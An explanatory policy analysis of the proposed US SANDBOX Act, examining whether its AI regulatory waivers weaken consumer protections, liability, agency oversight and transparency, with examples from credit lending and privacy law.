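# Why consumer advocates and AI safety groups call AI regulatory sandboxes waivers

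## What is an AI regulatory sandbox, and who calls it a waiver?

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products for a limited time under adjusted rules or with a regulator's help. The idea comes from financial regulation, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox in 2016 for firms with new financial technology. Governments have since tried it on artificial intelligence. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) lists AI sandboxes running or in preparation in Spain, Brazil, Singapore, the UK and the American states of Utah and Texas. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up their own.

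The term "AI regulatory sandbox" covers two kinds of arrangement. In one, a regulator offers companies advice, data or computing power but leaves every rule in force. In the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, launched in 2025, firms test AI tools on computing equipment and software from the chipmaker Nvidia, with support from the regulator, but gain no exemption by taking part. In the other kind, a government suspends some of its rules for the companies it admits, usually with conditions. Only this second kind could be called a waiver, meaning official permission not to follow a rule that would otherwise apply.

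The charge that AI regulatory sandboxes are waivers became common in the United States in September 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a federal sandbox that would suspend rules for AI companies in every sector of the economy. Consumer groups, unions and at least one AI safety organisation opposed it.

### The SANDBOX Act

Before he proposed a sandbox, Cruz helped lead an effort in June 2025 to attach a moratorium on state AI regulation to the Republican tax-and-spending package, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*. The House version barred states from enforcing AI rules for ten years, while the Senate version threatened their access to certain federal funds if they wrote such rules. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Later that month the Trump administration published its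 AI Action Plan, which recommended regulatory sandboxes, and on 10 September Cruz introduced a bill to create one. He called it the first step toward a new AI framework, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*.

The *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill (S. 2750), would put the sandbox programme under the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Companies would apply to the office for a "temporary waiver or modification" of federal rules. The word "waiver" is therefore the bill's own, and supporters use it too. The chip designer Arm, for example, endorsed the bill and praised its "transparent waiver process". Critics and supporters disagree about what a waiver takes away and what a company must do instead.

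An applicant would name each rule it wants lifted, give its reasons, and describe the expected benefits, the foreseeable risks and its plan for reducing them. Within 14 days, OSTP would send the application to the agency that enforces the rule. That agency would normally have 90 days to weigh the benefits against the risks and decide, though the Director could overrule a refusal on appeal. A successful applicant would then sign its own negotiated agreement with OSTP and the agency, in place of a rule that binds the whole industry. The agreement would list the waived rules and the company's duties to limit harm. The waiver would take effect only on signature and last two years, with up to four renewals. The company would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours and disclose its participation on a public website.

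Cruz's bill offers companies nothing like the data and computing power in the British scheme. OSTP may help a company fill in its application, for instance by identifying rules "eligible for a waiver", but the bill contains no programme to help with compliance. Its stated purposes are also narrower than the usual case for sandboxes. The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) describes the core purpose of an AI sandbox as "structured experimentation and regulatory learning", in which regulators watch how products interact with rules so that they can write better ones. The bill's four purposes are AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation, and do not include learning. Regulators might still learn a good deal from the reports that participants would have to file on risks and adverse incidents. The National Taxpayers Union, which favours limited government,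 does not object to sandboxes as such and wants a better-designed one.

The bill has made little headway, even though Cruz chairs the committee that would have to take it up. The American Institute of Physics' page on the *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* lists no co-sponsors and no action after its introduction. Opponents still treat it as a live proposal. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, criticised it again in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*. In the same month the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, made a similar charge against a separate sandbox for financial companies.

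### The consumer groups and the reach of a waiver

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen responded within hours of the bill's introduction. In *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*, its Big Tech accountability advocate, J.B. Branch, warned that companies with untested and unsafe products could receive "hall passes" from safety rules. The AFL-CIO (2025), the main federation of American unions, wrote to Congress in October opposing efforts to shield technology companies from "existing or future federal regulations".

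The broadest protest came on 9 December 2025, in a letter to congressional leaders from the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance that defends federal rulemaking. About eighty organisations signed, including Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the National Consumer Law Center. They wrote that the sandbox "is not about experimentation or innovation" but "about exemption", and criticised the bill's consumer protections, the White House's power over agencies and exemptions that could last ten years.

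The signatories also include Earthjustice, the United Steelworkers and the American Bird Conservancy, which are unusual signatories for a letter about AI. They signed because of the claim that the bill could arguably reach "any law or regulation" that binds an AI company, including labour, environmental and civil rights protections. If that is correct, the sandbox has much more to do with federal regulation as a whole than with AI policy in the ordinary sense.

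Whether it is correct depends on what counts as a "covered provision", the term in Senator Cruz's bill for what a company can ask to have waived. The bill bases its definition on section 804(3) of title 5 of the United States Code, part of a law on how Congress reviews agency rules. Under that section, a rule is roughly an agency's general statement, with future effect, that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. The section excludes rules for particular companies, such as approvals of individual mergers or rates, as well as personnel matters and internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. The bill adds associated guidance, bulletins and published answers to frequently asked questions, along with "any rule the adoption of which is expressly required by statute".

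The definition excludes statutes, which Congress passes, so only the rules that agencies issue under them can be waived. Kraus also reads the bill as covering practically any federal agency regulation, but not as allowing anyone to waive federal statutes, rescind state laws or modify consumers' private rights of action (their right to sue a company directly).

How much protection this leaves varies from case to case. Kraus gives examples of federal requirements that business groups and think tanks have asked OSTP to address:

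- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they turned down an application for credit, which is hard to meet with some AI models. That duty appears in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as well as in the regulation under it, so a lender with a waiver of the regulation would still owe the applicant a statement of reasons.
- Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wants the Federal Reserve to keep generative AI outside 2011 guidance on how banks manage the risks of quantitative models. Here the requirement is guidance and nothing more, and a waiver could dispose of it entirely.
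- The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points to transport regulations that assume a human operator. For cars, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to issue safety standards and left most of the content to the department. The order would survive a waiver, but the standard would not bind the company that held one.

A company could not obtain a waiver of the Clean Air Act or of Title VII, the statute against employment discrimination, but it could apply for a waiver of an emission limit that the Environmental Protection Agency had set under the Clean Air Act if its product or production method used AI. So the coalition was wrong about "any law", if "law" means statute, and nearly right about "any regulation". Public Citizen's wording in September, "any federal regulation that touches on an AI product or service", was more accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's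 *Letter Opposing S. 2750* describes "waivers of federal law", which is defensible because regulations have the force of law, but will mislead most readers.

The AI requirement does not narrow eligibility much. A product, business model or production method is eligible if it "uses or contains, in whole or in part" an AI system. An insurer that processes claims with AI would qualify, as would a company that trains AI models. The law firm Steptoe, which has no evident reason to exaggerate the scope, also found it wide. Steptoe's *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion* names financial regulation, the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection rules and possibly export controls on AI hardware as candidates for waiver.

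However, a sandbox adds less as an administration withdraws more rules by itself. The Trump administration has been removing rules without any sandbox. Kraus notes that within a month of the administration taking office, two federal agencies had taken AI-related guidance off their websites.

Some critics were more mistaken about state law. S. 2750 has no provision that blocks states from passing and enforcing their own AI laws, and it instructs OSTP to share information with similar state programmes and coordinate reviews with them. Yet the coalition called the bill "a moratorium by another name", and *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills*, from the AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the technology industry, places it among bills that do block state laws. The CHRO Association, which represents human resources executives, had the opposite complaint. Its *SANDBOX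 Act Proposed to Advance AI Innovation* warns that companies would still face a patchwork of state requirements. The critics' suspicion has some basis, because Cruz's wider framework calls for federal action against "burdensome" state rules, but that is a separate proposal and the sandbox could pass without it.

### What supporters claim for it

Cruz argued for the sandbox at a hearing on the AI Action Plan, the day the bill was introduced. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, Cruz said that outdated federal rules obstruct new uses of AI and that the United States cannot risk the delay because it is in a race with China. Cruz also answered the waiver charge in advance, saying that a sandbox is "NOT a free pass" and that people who create or use AI "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else". Cruz gave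 consumer protection, contract, negligence and copyright law as examples.

Cruz's reply and the coalition's claim both depend on an ambiguity in the word "laws". If it means statutes and judge-made law, Cruz is largely right. If it also includes regulations, a participant would not be following the same laws as everyone else, because the company applied for an exemption from some of them.

The argument about outdated rules is the better of the two. A vehicle standard that assumes a driver makes little sense for a car without one, and Kraus grants that when regulation slows useful AI, "real people bear real costs". But Kraus also observes that self-driving cars arguably need new standards rather than no standards. The bill lets an agency either modify a rule or waive it, and does not favour modification.

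Competition with China is a reason for deregulation in general, but it does not explain why a sandbox is the right instrument. It can also justify more rules. Kraus gives the example of a proposed requirement that advanced AI chips carry location tracking, which would help the United States enforce its export controls. In testimony to a House committee in December 2025, Branch (2025) argued that regulation and competitiveness are compatible, and that a lack of early guardrails in earlier technological revolutions had multiplied harms and eroded public trust.

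The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Chamber of Commerce. In the committee's *WTAS* ("what they are saying"), a collection of endorsements, Microsoft commits to little, offering thanks and saying it looks forward to working on the bill. Meta is more specific. It welcomes the "broad scope" of the sandbox, which it says could benefit "a wide range of business practices". The eighty organisations also consider the bill broad.

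### A split among AI safety groups

Organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI did not back the consumer groups. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that educates policymakers and the public about AI, came closest. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told reporters on 10 September that the bill "removes much-needed oversight" while large tech companies refuse to be open about the risks of advanced AI. Common Dreams' *Advocates Warn Against Ted Cruz's Industry-Friendly 'Sandbox' for AI* carried his statement alongside Public Citizen's.

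Steinhauser expanded on this in an American Thinker op-ed, *Who gets to play in the AI sandbox?*, asking whether the public would learn which companies received waivers, and why. The bill partly addresses this by requiring participants to disclose their status and OSTP to name them in a yearly report to Congress, with the application papers. Steinhauser also asked what standard a regulation must meet before it counts as a burden, and the bill does have a real gap here. An applicant must explain why it needs the waiver, but the test for approval is how the benefits of the company's plan compare with its risks. No agency would have to find that the rule was outdated or that it had held anything back.

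Yet Steinhauser argues in the op-ed that states should create their own sandboxes, "like Texas has already done". The Texas programme also relieves participants of some legal requirements, so Steinhauser's objection is to who grants waivers, not to waivers themselves. Steinhauser did not want that power in the hands of a White House office whose director, according to the op-ed, has longstanding ties to the industry.

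Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, took a friendlier view. MacKenzie's announcement of the bill for ARI, *Sen. Cruz Introduces AI Sandbox Legislation*, calls it a "federal regulatory waiver" in the subheading, evidently without meaning it as an insult. Brad Carson, ARI's president, described a "well-defined sandbox" as an important part of AI policy, thanked Cruz for a "serious proposal" and offered to help refine it. Carson supported the idea but withheld judgement on this version, saying lawmakers had to consider the sandbox's limits because nobody wanted a repeat of the "reckless behavior" of social media companies.

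Neither group signed the coalition's letter in December, and neither did the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI or the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also campaign on AI risk. This proves little, as the coalition may never have asked them. Still, the opposition to the SANDBOX Act has come mainly from consumer, labour, civil rights and environmental groups, with the Alliance for Secure AI as the clearest opponent among AI safety groups.

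By September 2026, groups from both camps had signed a letter to Senate leaders asking for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI" set by the government (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories included the Alliance for Secure AI, those three organisations and Public Citizen. The letter does not mention sandboxes, and one can consistently want both strict standards and a place to test exceptions to them. But the SANDBOX Act's definition of a covered provision has no cut-off date, and it expressly includes rules that Congress has ordered an agency to write. If the Act became law and Congress told an agency to set safety standards for advanced AI, a developer could apply for a waiver from those standards unless Congress wrote in an exception.

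## Would companies in the sandbox escape liability for harm?

In the headline of its statement on the SANDBOX Act, Public Citizen said the bill puts public safety at risk "in favor of corporate immunity". Immunity usually means protection from lawsuits or prosecution, but Public Citizen did not claim there that anyone would lose the right to sue. It objected to the breadth of the waivers, the White House's power over agencies and the route to permanent repeal. Three months later, Branch's *From Principles to Policy* (2025), the testimony to the House committee, applied the same phrase to attempts to block state AI laws. Public Citizen seems to use "corporate immunity" to mean freedom from regulation in general.

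The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards claimed that the U.S. Senate bill would exempt companies "from responsibility for the harms they cause". Section 702(k), which sets the terms for every company that holds a waiver, mostly contradicts this, though it does protect companies from the government.

### Who could still bring a case

Federal agencies would lose the most power to act against companies. While a waiver is in effect and the company keeps to its written agreement, the company is not subject to "criminal or civil enforcement" of the rules named in the waiver. No agency could fine it or suspend or revoke its licence for breaking them. "Immunity" is a fair word for this, though it may not last. The law firm Steptoe points out that the ban on penalties applies "during the period" of the waiver, so an agency might be able to punish a company afterwards for what it did in the sandbox.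 Steptoe suspects the drafters meant the protection to be indefinite but failed to write that down.

Immunity from prosecution is narrower and covers only offences that the waiver expressly identifies. A waiver can reach only agency rules and guidance, so companies can still be prosecuted for fraud and other crimes defined by statute. But deliberately breaching some regulations, such as export controls, is also a crime, and a waiver could cover that.

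Consumers keep their existing rights to sue for "actual damages or an equitable remedy". Actual damages are money to make up for an actual loss. An equitable remedy is typically a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as an injunction against selling a dangerous product. In an article for companies that might apply, Steptoe warns that consumers could bring private claims even over conduct that a waiver covers. So the coalition's claim is wrong as stated, because a company whose AI product injured a customer could still have to pay for the injury.

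The bill is less clear about statutory damages, which are sums fixed by law that a person can claim without proving a loss, and punitive damages, which are meant to punish. Section 702(k) mentions neither. Both probably survive, because a waiver cannot change the statutes that provide for statutory damages and some punitive damages, or the state judge-made law that is the main basis for punitive damages. But a company could argue that a claim for punitive damages over a waived rule is "civil enforcement" of that rule, and that Congress chose to save only two remedies. Both readings are legal inference, since no court has interpreted the bill.

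The bill also doesn't define "consumer", so a pedestrian hit by a driverless car may not count as one. The pedestrian could still sue for negligence under state law. Courts often treat the breach of a safety regulation as evidence of negligence, but the pedestrian might not be able to use that argument, because the car company would reply that the regulation did not apply to it.

People who live near a data centre would have a similar problem. The American Prospect's *Ted Cruz Attempts to Exempt Big Tech From the Law* (2025) cites Elon Musk's company xAI, which ran gas turbines without a permit to power its data centre in South Memphis. In June 2025 the NAACP and the Southern Environmental Law Center announced that they would sue under the Clean Air Act. The magazine argued that the SANDBOX Act would prevent such lawsuits because xAI could ask for a waiver of the Clean Air Act itself. The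 bill does not allow that, but if xAI persuaded the government to waive a federal emission rule on which a lawsuit depended, the neighbours could not easily rely on a clause that protects consumers. Steptoe considers it unclear whether "citizen suits" of this kind, brought on behalf of the public, could go ahead.

According to Steptoe, state authorities could probably still enforce their own laws. But Branch told The American Prospect that companies with a federal waiver would argue that state law no longer applied to them. They may well argue this, but the bill gives them little support, because it doesn't affect any law "not included in a waiver".

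### A loan refused by an AI model

The rule that lenders must explain each credit refusal, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants to relax, is a good test of these terms. Suppose a lender uses an AI model so complex that its staff cannot tell why it turned down a particular person, and the lender applies for a waiver of the rule.

The sandbox cannot waive all of that duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (U.S. Code, *Equal Credit Opportunity*, 2020) requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within thirty days of receiving a complete application. Anyone the lender refuses is entitled to a statement of the "specific reasons".

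The rest is in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Act. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes its rule that a lender cannot simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually scored and include all the main ones. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, but must name it even if its connection with creditworthiness is obscure, as with "age of automobile". In separate guidance on AI and complex credit models, the CFPB told lenders that they could not pick reasons from its sample forms if those were not the real reasons.

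If the lender had Regulation B's requirements waived, it might avoid liability even if it gave much vaguer reasons, such as "insufficient credit profile". A court would have to decide whether that was specific enough under the statute alone, and its decision is hard to predict.

The CFPB and the banking regulators that share its enforcement work could not penalise the lender for breaking the waived parts of Regulation B. They could probably still enforce the statute's own requirement to give specific reasons, because a waiver does not cover it. This is an inference from the text, and an agency that had just agreed to the waiver would be reluctant to bring such a case.

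The borrower has more options. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities*, a lender that breaks the Act or the regulation is liable for actual damages and, in an individual case, up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Courts can also issue orders and award legal fees. The borrower could certainly sue over a breach of the Act, but it is unclear whether a lender can break a regulation that the government has waived.

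The bill's wording supports both answers. Its opening provision frees participants from the "enforcement, licensing, or authorization requirements" of waived rules. That suggests a waiver only stops the government from enforcing a rule, while the duty survives for private lawsuits, which fits Steptoe's reading. Yet an applicant must confirm that it will have to comply with all statutes and regulations "after the conclusion" of the test, which implies that it need not comply with all of them before then. On the second reading, the borrower would keep the right to sue over Regulation B, but there would be no violation to sue over. The first reading seems more natural because the bill expressly protects consumers' claims, but a lender's lawyers would argue for the second.

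Lenders in the sandbox would have another argument under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender is not liable under that Act for anything it does in good faith in line with an official CFPB rule or interpretation, or with an approval from an authorised CFPB official. The head of the agency has to sign the sandbox agreement, so a lender could present the agreement as such an approval. The borrower could answer that the Act means approvals issued under the CFPB's own procedures, and a sandbox waiver comes through a White House programme. If the lender won this point, it would escape the claim even though the SANDBOX Act does not take away anyone's right to sue.

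Even a borrower who won might not get much. To recover actual damages, the borrower would have to prove how much the missing explanation cost them, for example because they took a more expensive loan when nobody had pointed out a mistake in their credit record. Such losses are often small or hard to prove, so the uncertainty over punitive damages matters more here than it would after a car crash.

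Discrimination would remain illegal, and a borrower who sued could demand to see the lender's standards for granting credit. But a borrower often first suspects discrimination because of the reasons the lender gives for its decision. The ACLU raised the same concern about missing notices when it criticized the separate financial sandbox.

### Notices, reports and agreements

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* promises "safeguards to mitigate against health, public safety, or fraud risks". One is a public notice. Before a company offers a product to consumers under a waiver, it must disclose "through a publicly accessible website or similar public means" that it is in the programme. The notice must warn, where relevant, that the product is still in testing, may not work as intended and may expose people to certain risks.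 It must also state that the company is not immune from existing civil liability, and tell consumers where in the federal government they can complain.

The coalition objected that this is not enough protection, especially for children and older people, who should not have to serve as "test subjects". The notice is indeed weak protection, because the lender in the example could publish it on a web page that the borrower never visits. The bill does not require the lender to tell applicants individually, ask for their consent or offer them a decision without the AI model. It also does not require anyone to act on a complaint.

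But the coalition was wrong to write that a notice is "all the bill would require". The company must also sign an agreement on how it will limit the risks that the agency has identified, and report harmful incidents to the White House office and the agency within 72 hours. These are real obligations, though both have gaps:

- The agreement has to address risks "described in the record of the agency decision". If an agency misses its deadline, the application can go ahead with no such record, and it is unclear what the company would then have to promise.
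- The 72 hours run from the incident and not from its discovery, as Steptoe notes. A company could therefore break the rule before it knew that anything had happened. For a lender whose model had been treating some applicants unfairly for months, the deadline would mean very little.
- The reports go to the government. The bill does not require the company to tell the people it harmed.

A company that breaks its agreement gets 30 days to fix the breach, and the Director of the White House office can grant further 30-day periods. After that, the Director may revoke the waiver but does not have to. However, the company's protection depends on complying with the agreement, so on a plain reading, an agency could penalise it for breaking the waived rules during those 30 days, without waiting for revocation.

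The more serious weakness is that the bill expressly allows revocation only when a company breaks its agreement. If a product hurt people in a way the agreement did not address, and the company reported the harm on time, the Director would have no clear power to end the waiver early. The agreement could include a clause granting that power, but the bill does not require one.

The coalition also complained, correctly, that agencies need not consult the people at risk. For each application, an agency is required to consult only "the private sector and technical experts." The public could comment on the general criteria for assessing risk, but not necessarily on a particular lender's request. The coalition also claimed that applicants "rather than regulators" would drive the risk assessments. This is only half right, because the applicant writes the first assessment but the agency is supposed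 to make its own.

### Does financial loss count?

When an agency reviews an application, it compares the benefits with the risks to health and safety, of "economic damage", and of unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill defines a risk of economic damage as one likely to cause "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". That excludes purely financial losses, which most people would expect the term to include. The definition would cover a robot that scratches a customer's car, but not a model that charges a customer too much interest.

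Purely financial losses can still count as the result of an unfair or deceptive practice. The bill defines these practices by reference to the Federal Trade Commission Act and two of the Commission's policy statements. Under those statements, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Monetary harm normally counts as injury.

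The bill takes financial loss into account only if someone also shows deception or unfairness. A lender that refuses a creditworthy applicant by honest mistake may have been neither deceptive nor unfair. The website notice could even help some companies, since a customer warned that a product might fail could arguably have avoided the loss.

The same definitions presumably determine which incidents a company must report, although the bill defines only the "risk" of economic damage, while the reporting duty refers to "economic damage". Discrimination and loss of privacy are not among the three listed risks. An agency could still record them, because its list of foreseeable risks is open-ended, but the bill does not mention them in the comparison the agency must make.

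### The harms that critics cite

Public Citizen warned that unregulated products could threaten children's safety, consumers' privacy and American democracy. The coalition's letter links to an Associated Press report on a lawsuit over ChatGPT and a suicide. Branch's testimony adds automated discrimination, workplace surveillance, fraud and AI-generated sexual abuse material. These harms are serious, but a waiver makes them more likely only if a federal rule against them exists.

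When Cruz introduced the bill, there were few federal rules on chatbots and children to waive. No federal regulation set out how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager, for example. Bereaved families have sued under state negligence and product liability law, and a waiver would not affect those claims. There were also few federal rules on political deepfakes. Branch told the committee that states had acted because Congress had "failed to enact meaningful AI regulations". Sexual abuse material is a crime under federal statutes, which cannot be waived.

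Privacy is the critics' best example. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which Kraus credits with "meaningful privacy requirements", leaves most of the detail to a Federal Trade Commission rule. Under that rule, companies generally need a parent's consent before they collect personal data online from a child under 13. The maker of an AI toy could apply to have that rule waived. The clause that preserves consumers' existing rights to sue would not let parents sue under the Act, because only the Commission and state authorities can enforce it.

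The federal health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) work in much the same way, and patients cannot sue under them either. Steptoe names these rules as a candidate for waivers. The American Prospect warns that mental health chatbots could use a waiver to sell patient data. HIPAA mainly covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it would apply to a hospital's chatbot but already doesn't apply to many stand-alone ones.

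The magazine was less accurate about discrimination. It suggested that the maker of an AI hiring tool could "simply get a waiver" of Title VII. Title VII is a statute, which the sandbox could not waive, so rejected applicants would keep their right to sue. The company could at most escape agency rules and guidance on hiring tests. The magazine's smart fridge example is better because the Consumer Product Safety Commission's safety rules are regulations. The Commission could not fine the manufacturer for breaking a waived rule, but someone injured by the fridge could still sue.

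Cruz responds that judges already apply existing law, such as consumer protection and negligence, to AI cases. "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI," he said at the September hearing, according to White's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership with sandbox*. This is a good reply to the claim that companies would escape all responsibility, but it does not hold for waived rules. A lender that used an old-fashioned scorecard and hid its reasons would risk a penalty under Regulation B, while a competitor with an AI model and a waiver could hide its reasons without that risk.

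Lawsuits also remedy some harms better than others. A person injured by a driverless car knows about the injury and who caused it, but a borrower who is refused a loan with a vague explanation may not know there is anything to sue about.

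## Who would control the waivers, and could they become permanent?

Borrowers who cannot tell that a lender has wronged them depend on someone checking the lender in advance. Under the SANDBOX Act, the agency that enforces the rule does this check first, but it must meet a deadline, and the White House can overrule it.

Suppose the lender asks for a waiver of the CFPB's rule on explaining credit refusals. The U.S. Senate bill sets out these steps:

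1. The lender applies to OSTP, which has 14 days to send the completed application to the CFPB.
2. The CFPB has 90 days to approve or refuse it. It can request one extension of 30 days, though The American Prospect points out that the bill does not oblige the Director of OSTP to agree.
3. If the CFPB would approve the waiver only with better safeguards, it recommends changes. The lender gets 60 days to revise its application, and the CFPB gets up to 60 days to review it again.
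4. If the CFPB refuses, the lender can appeal to the Director, who has 60 days to decide.
5. After an approval, the Director has 45 days to give the lender a written agreement. The waiver takes effect when the lender enters into that agreement with the Director and the head of the CFPB.

A lender that won approval at the first attempt could have its agreement within 149 days. If the CFPB took an extension and then refused, and the Director reversed the refusal, the limit would be 239 days plus the time the lender spent writing its appeal. If an application involves several agencies, each decides whether to waive its own rules, so one agency's refusal does not stop the others from waiving theirs.

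### If the agency misses its deadline

Public Citizen exaggerated in claiming that the bill would "automatically grant waivers" if an agency did not act within 90 days. If the CFPB missed its deadline, the Director "shall presume" that the agency did not object and "may proceed with the application". The Director would have to make that presumption but could choose whether to proceed, and a waiver would still require a signed agreement. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards was more accurate in writing that OSTP could "move ahead" without the agency's decision.

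The difference is small for a Director who favours the waiver. The head of the CFPB would still have to sign the agreement, but the bill does not provide for a refusal at that stage. A court might well treat the signature as a formality, because a right to withhold it would make the presumption pointless. The President can also dismiss the head of the CFPB.

The American Prospect warns that companies could make agencies miss their deadlines by "flooding the zone" with applications. The bill limits neither the number of applications nor the number of rules in each, and the magazine notes that agencies have lost many staff. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that likes the idea of a federal sandbox, also criticises the bill for giving agencies expensive new work without funding it. The idea that companies would flood agencies on purpose is speculation, but understaffed agencies could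 miss deadlines anyway.

The CFPB would also have to do more paperwork to refuse a waiver than to approve one. A refusal would have to explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that harm was, and why the agency could not approve part of the application or fix the rest. An approval would have to list the risks and describe any safeguards, but not explain why the benefits were greater, and the agency would not have to write anything if it simply didn't respond.

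### Overruling an agency

Public Citizen called the Director's power to reverse a refusal "unprecedented". Critics tend to leave out one limit on this power. On appeal, the Director is supposed to decide whether the company has "sufficiently" addressed the agency's concerns, and must explain in writing how the company has mitigated them. On a plain reading, the Director could not approve the lender's waiver just because it would create jobs.

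However, the Director alone judges whether the company has done enough, and the bill gives the agency no chance to answer the appeal. The Director would also work from the company's own account of how it would reduce the risks. The coalition's complaint that applicants would drive the risk assessments is therefore much closer to the truth here than in the first review, where it is only half right.

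The Director may also know less about those risks than the agency does. In *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, Nabil (2025) observes that OSTP is not a regulator and lacks the specialist knowledge of bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, objected that OSTP could overrule even independent agencies like the Federal Trade Commission, and the bill does cover such agencies.

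OSTP could also start the process itself by proposing a waiver of any covered provision if, "in the opinion of the Director", it would advance the development or use of AI in the United States. The bill specifies in detail what a company's application must contain but sets no such requirements for the Director's proposal. The hardest part of the process to defend is that, if the agency refused, the Director would write a statement answering its objections and then rule on that statement. As Kraus describes it, OSTP could "decide whether to approve its own appeal".

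Other companies could then apply to use the Director's waiver, each with its own written agreement. The bill provides for this only when the Director made the original application, although The American Prospect suggests that it would happen with every waiver. The Director's waiver would be much more like suspending a rule for a whole industry than testing one product.

Courts could review four of these decisions because the bill lists them as final: an agency's recorded decision, the grant of a renewal, the Director's failure to provide an agreement, and a revocation. The lender could therefore contest a refusal by the CFPB, and a consumer group could contest an approval if it could show that the approval harmed it or its members.

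The list omits both ways of bypassing an agency. If the agency stays silent, it produces no recorded decision to challenge. If the Director overrules the agency, the Director files a record, but under a subsection the list does not include. Courts might review these decisions anyway, because general administrative law allows challenges to final agency action and the bill does not make its list exclusive. The government would presumably argue that Congress omitted these decisions on purpose.

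### The "sweetheart deal"

The Tech Oversight Project called the bill a "sweetheart deal for Big Tech CEOs". It predicted that companies whose chief executives donate to President Trump would follow one set of rules and start-ups another.

Goodwin (2025) makes this argument more fully in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*. Goodwin is policy director of the Center for Progressive Reform, which signed the coalition's letter. OIRA is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, through which the White House has reviewed agencies' rules for decades. Its interventions usually help a whole industry, whereas the SANDBOX Act would help one company at a time. Goodwin thinks this invites a different kind of corruption, in which a business might, for example, donate to a presidential library fund hoping to get a waiver.

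Goodwin's evidence comes from other exemptions. The Trump administration set up an email address where industrial plants could ask to be excused from toxic air pollution standards, although under the law the government seems to be meant to wait for requests. It also temporarily exempted the drug company Pfizer from a tariff, and in return Pfizer agreed to charge state Medicaid programmes less for some drugs. The Pfizer deal is a weak example of favouritism, since the public got something for it. But it shows how a government can use an exemption to bargain with a company, and nothing in the SANDBOX Act would prevent that.

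Goodwin does not object to all waivers. Congress has long allowed agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Railroad Administration to grant them. There, the head of the agency decides, not the President, and the public can comment. Under the SANDBOX Act, the public would have no right to comment on the lender's application.

Supporters of a federal sandbox have the same worry. The Cato Institute warns that presidents could give favoured firms "a decade of preferential treatment". Nabil notes that a waiver helps the company that gets it while its competitors must still obey the rule, which rewards companies with good connections. These writers generally favour less regulation, so the charge of favouritism is not just a partisan attack on Trump.

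Supporters can point to several safeguards. OSTP would have to publish its criteria, and agencies and the Director would have to explain refusals in writing. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* emphasises the reports to Congress, in which OSTP would have to name the participants, list the waived rules, count the consumers affected and describe any harm. Goodwin's claim that the bill offers "little transparency" is too harsh.

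These safeguards would make favouritism easier to discover, but they would do little to stop it. The published criteria concern the risks of an application, not which companies should be admitted. Nabil points out that most state laws on financial technology sandboxes do set specific entry requirements. And Congress might not learn about a waiver until a year after it began. A start-up that an agency turned down could at least go to court and cite a larger rival's waiver.

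Any company may apply to use the Director's own waivers, so they pose less risk of favouritism than ordinary waivers but could also do more to weaken a rule.

### Ten years of waivers

A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it up to four times, for two years each time, so the maximum is ten years. Nabil gives a maximum of twelve, perhaps because the programme would end twelve years after OSTP set it up. Only a company whose waiver began in the programme's first two years could be sure of having time for the full ten.

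The Director "shall grant" a renewal unless relevant information or circumstances have materially changed, or the company has broken its agreement and cannot fix the breach. Renewal is therefore easier than the coalition's description of approval "in two-year increments" suggests. The agency has no say in this, and nobody has to weigh the benefits against the risks again or show that there is still anything to learn from the test. If the lender's model turned out to treat some applicants unfairly, the Director could call that a material change and require a new application, but the CFPB could not insist on one if the Director did not.

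The duty to renew would also bind later administrations. According to Nabil, the Biden administration closed a CFPB sandbox in 2022 and the Trump administration reopened it in 2025. A new administration could not end SANDBOX Act waivers as easily. Its agencies could refuse new applications, but its Director would have to keep renewing existing waivers unless one of the two exceptions applied.

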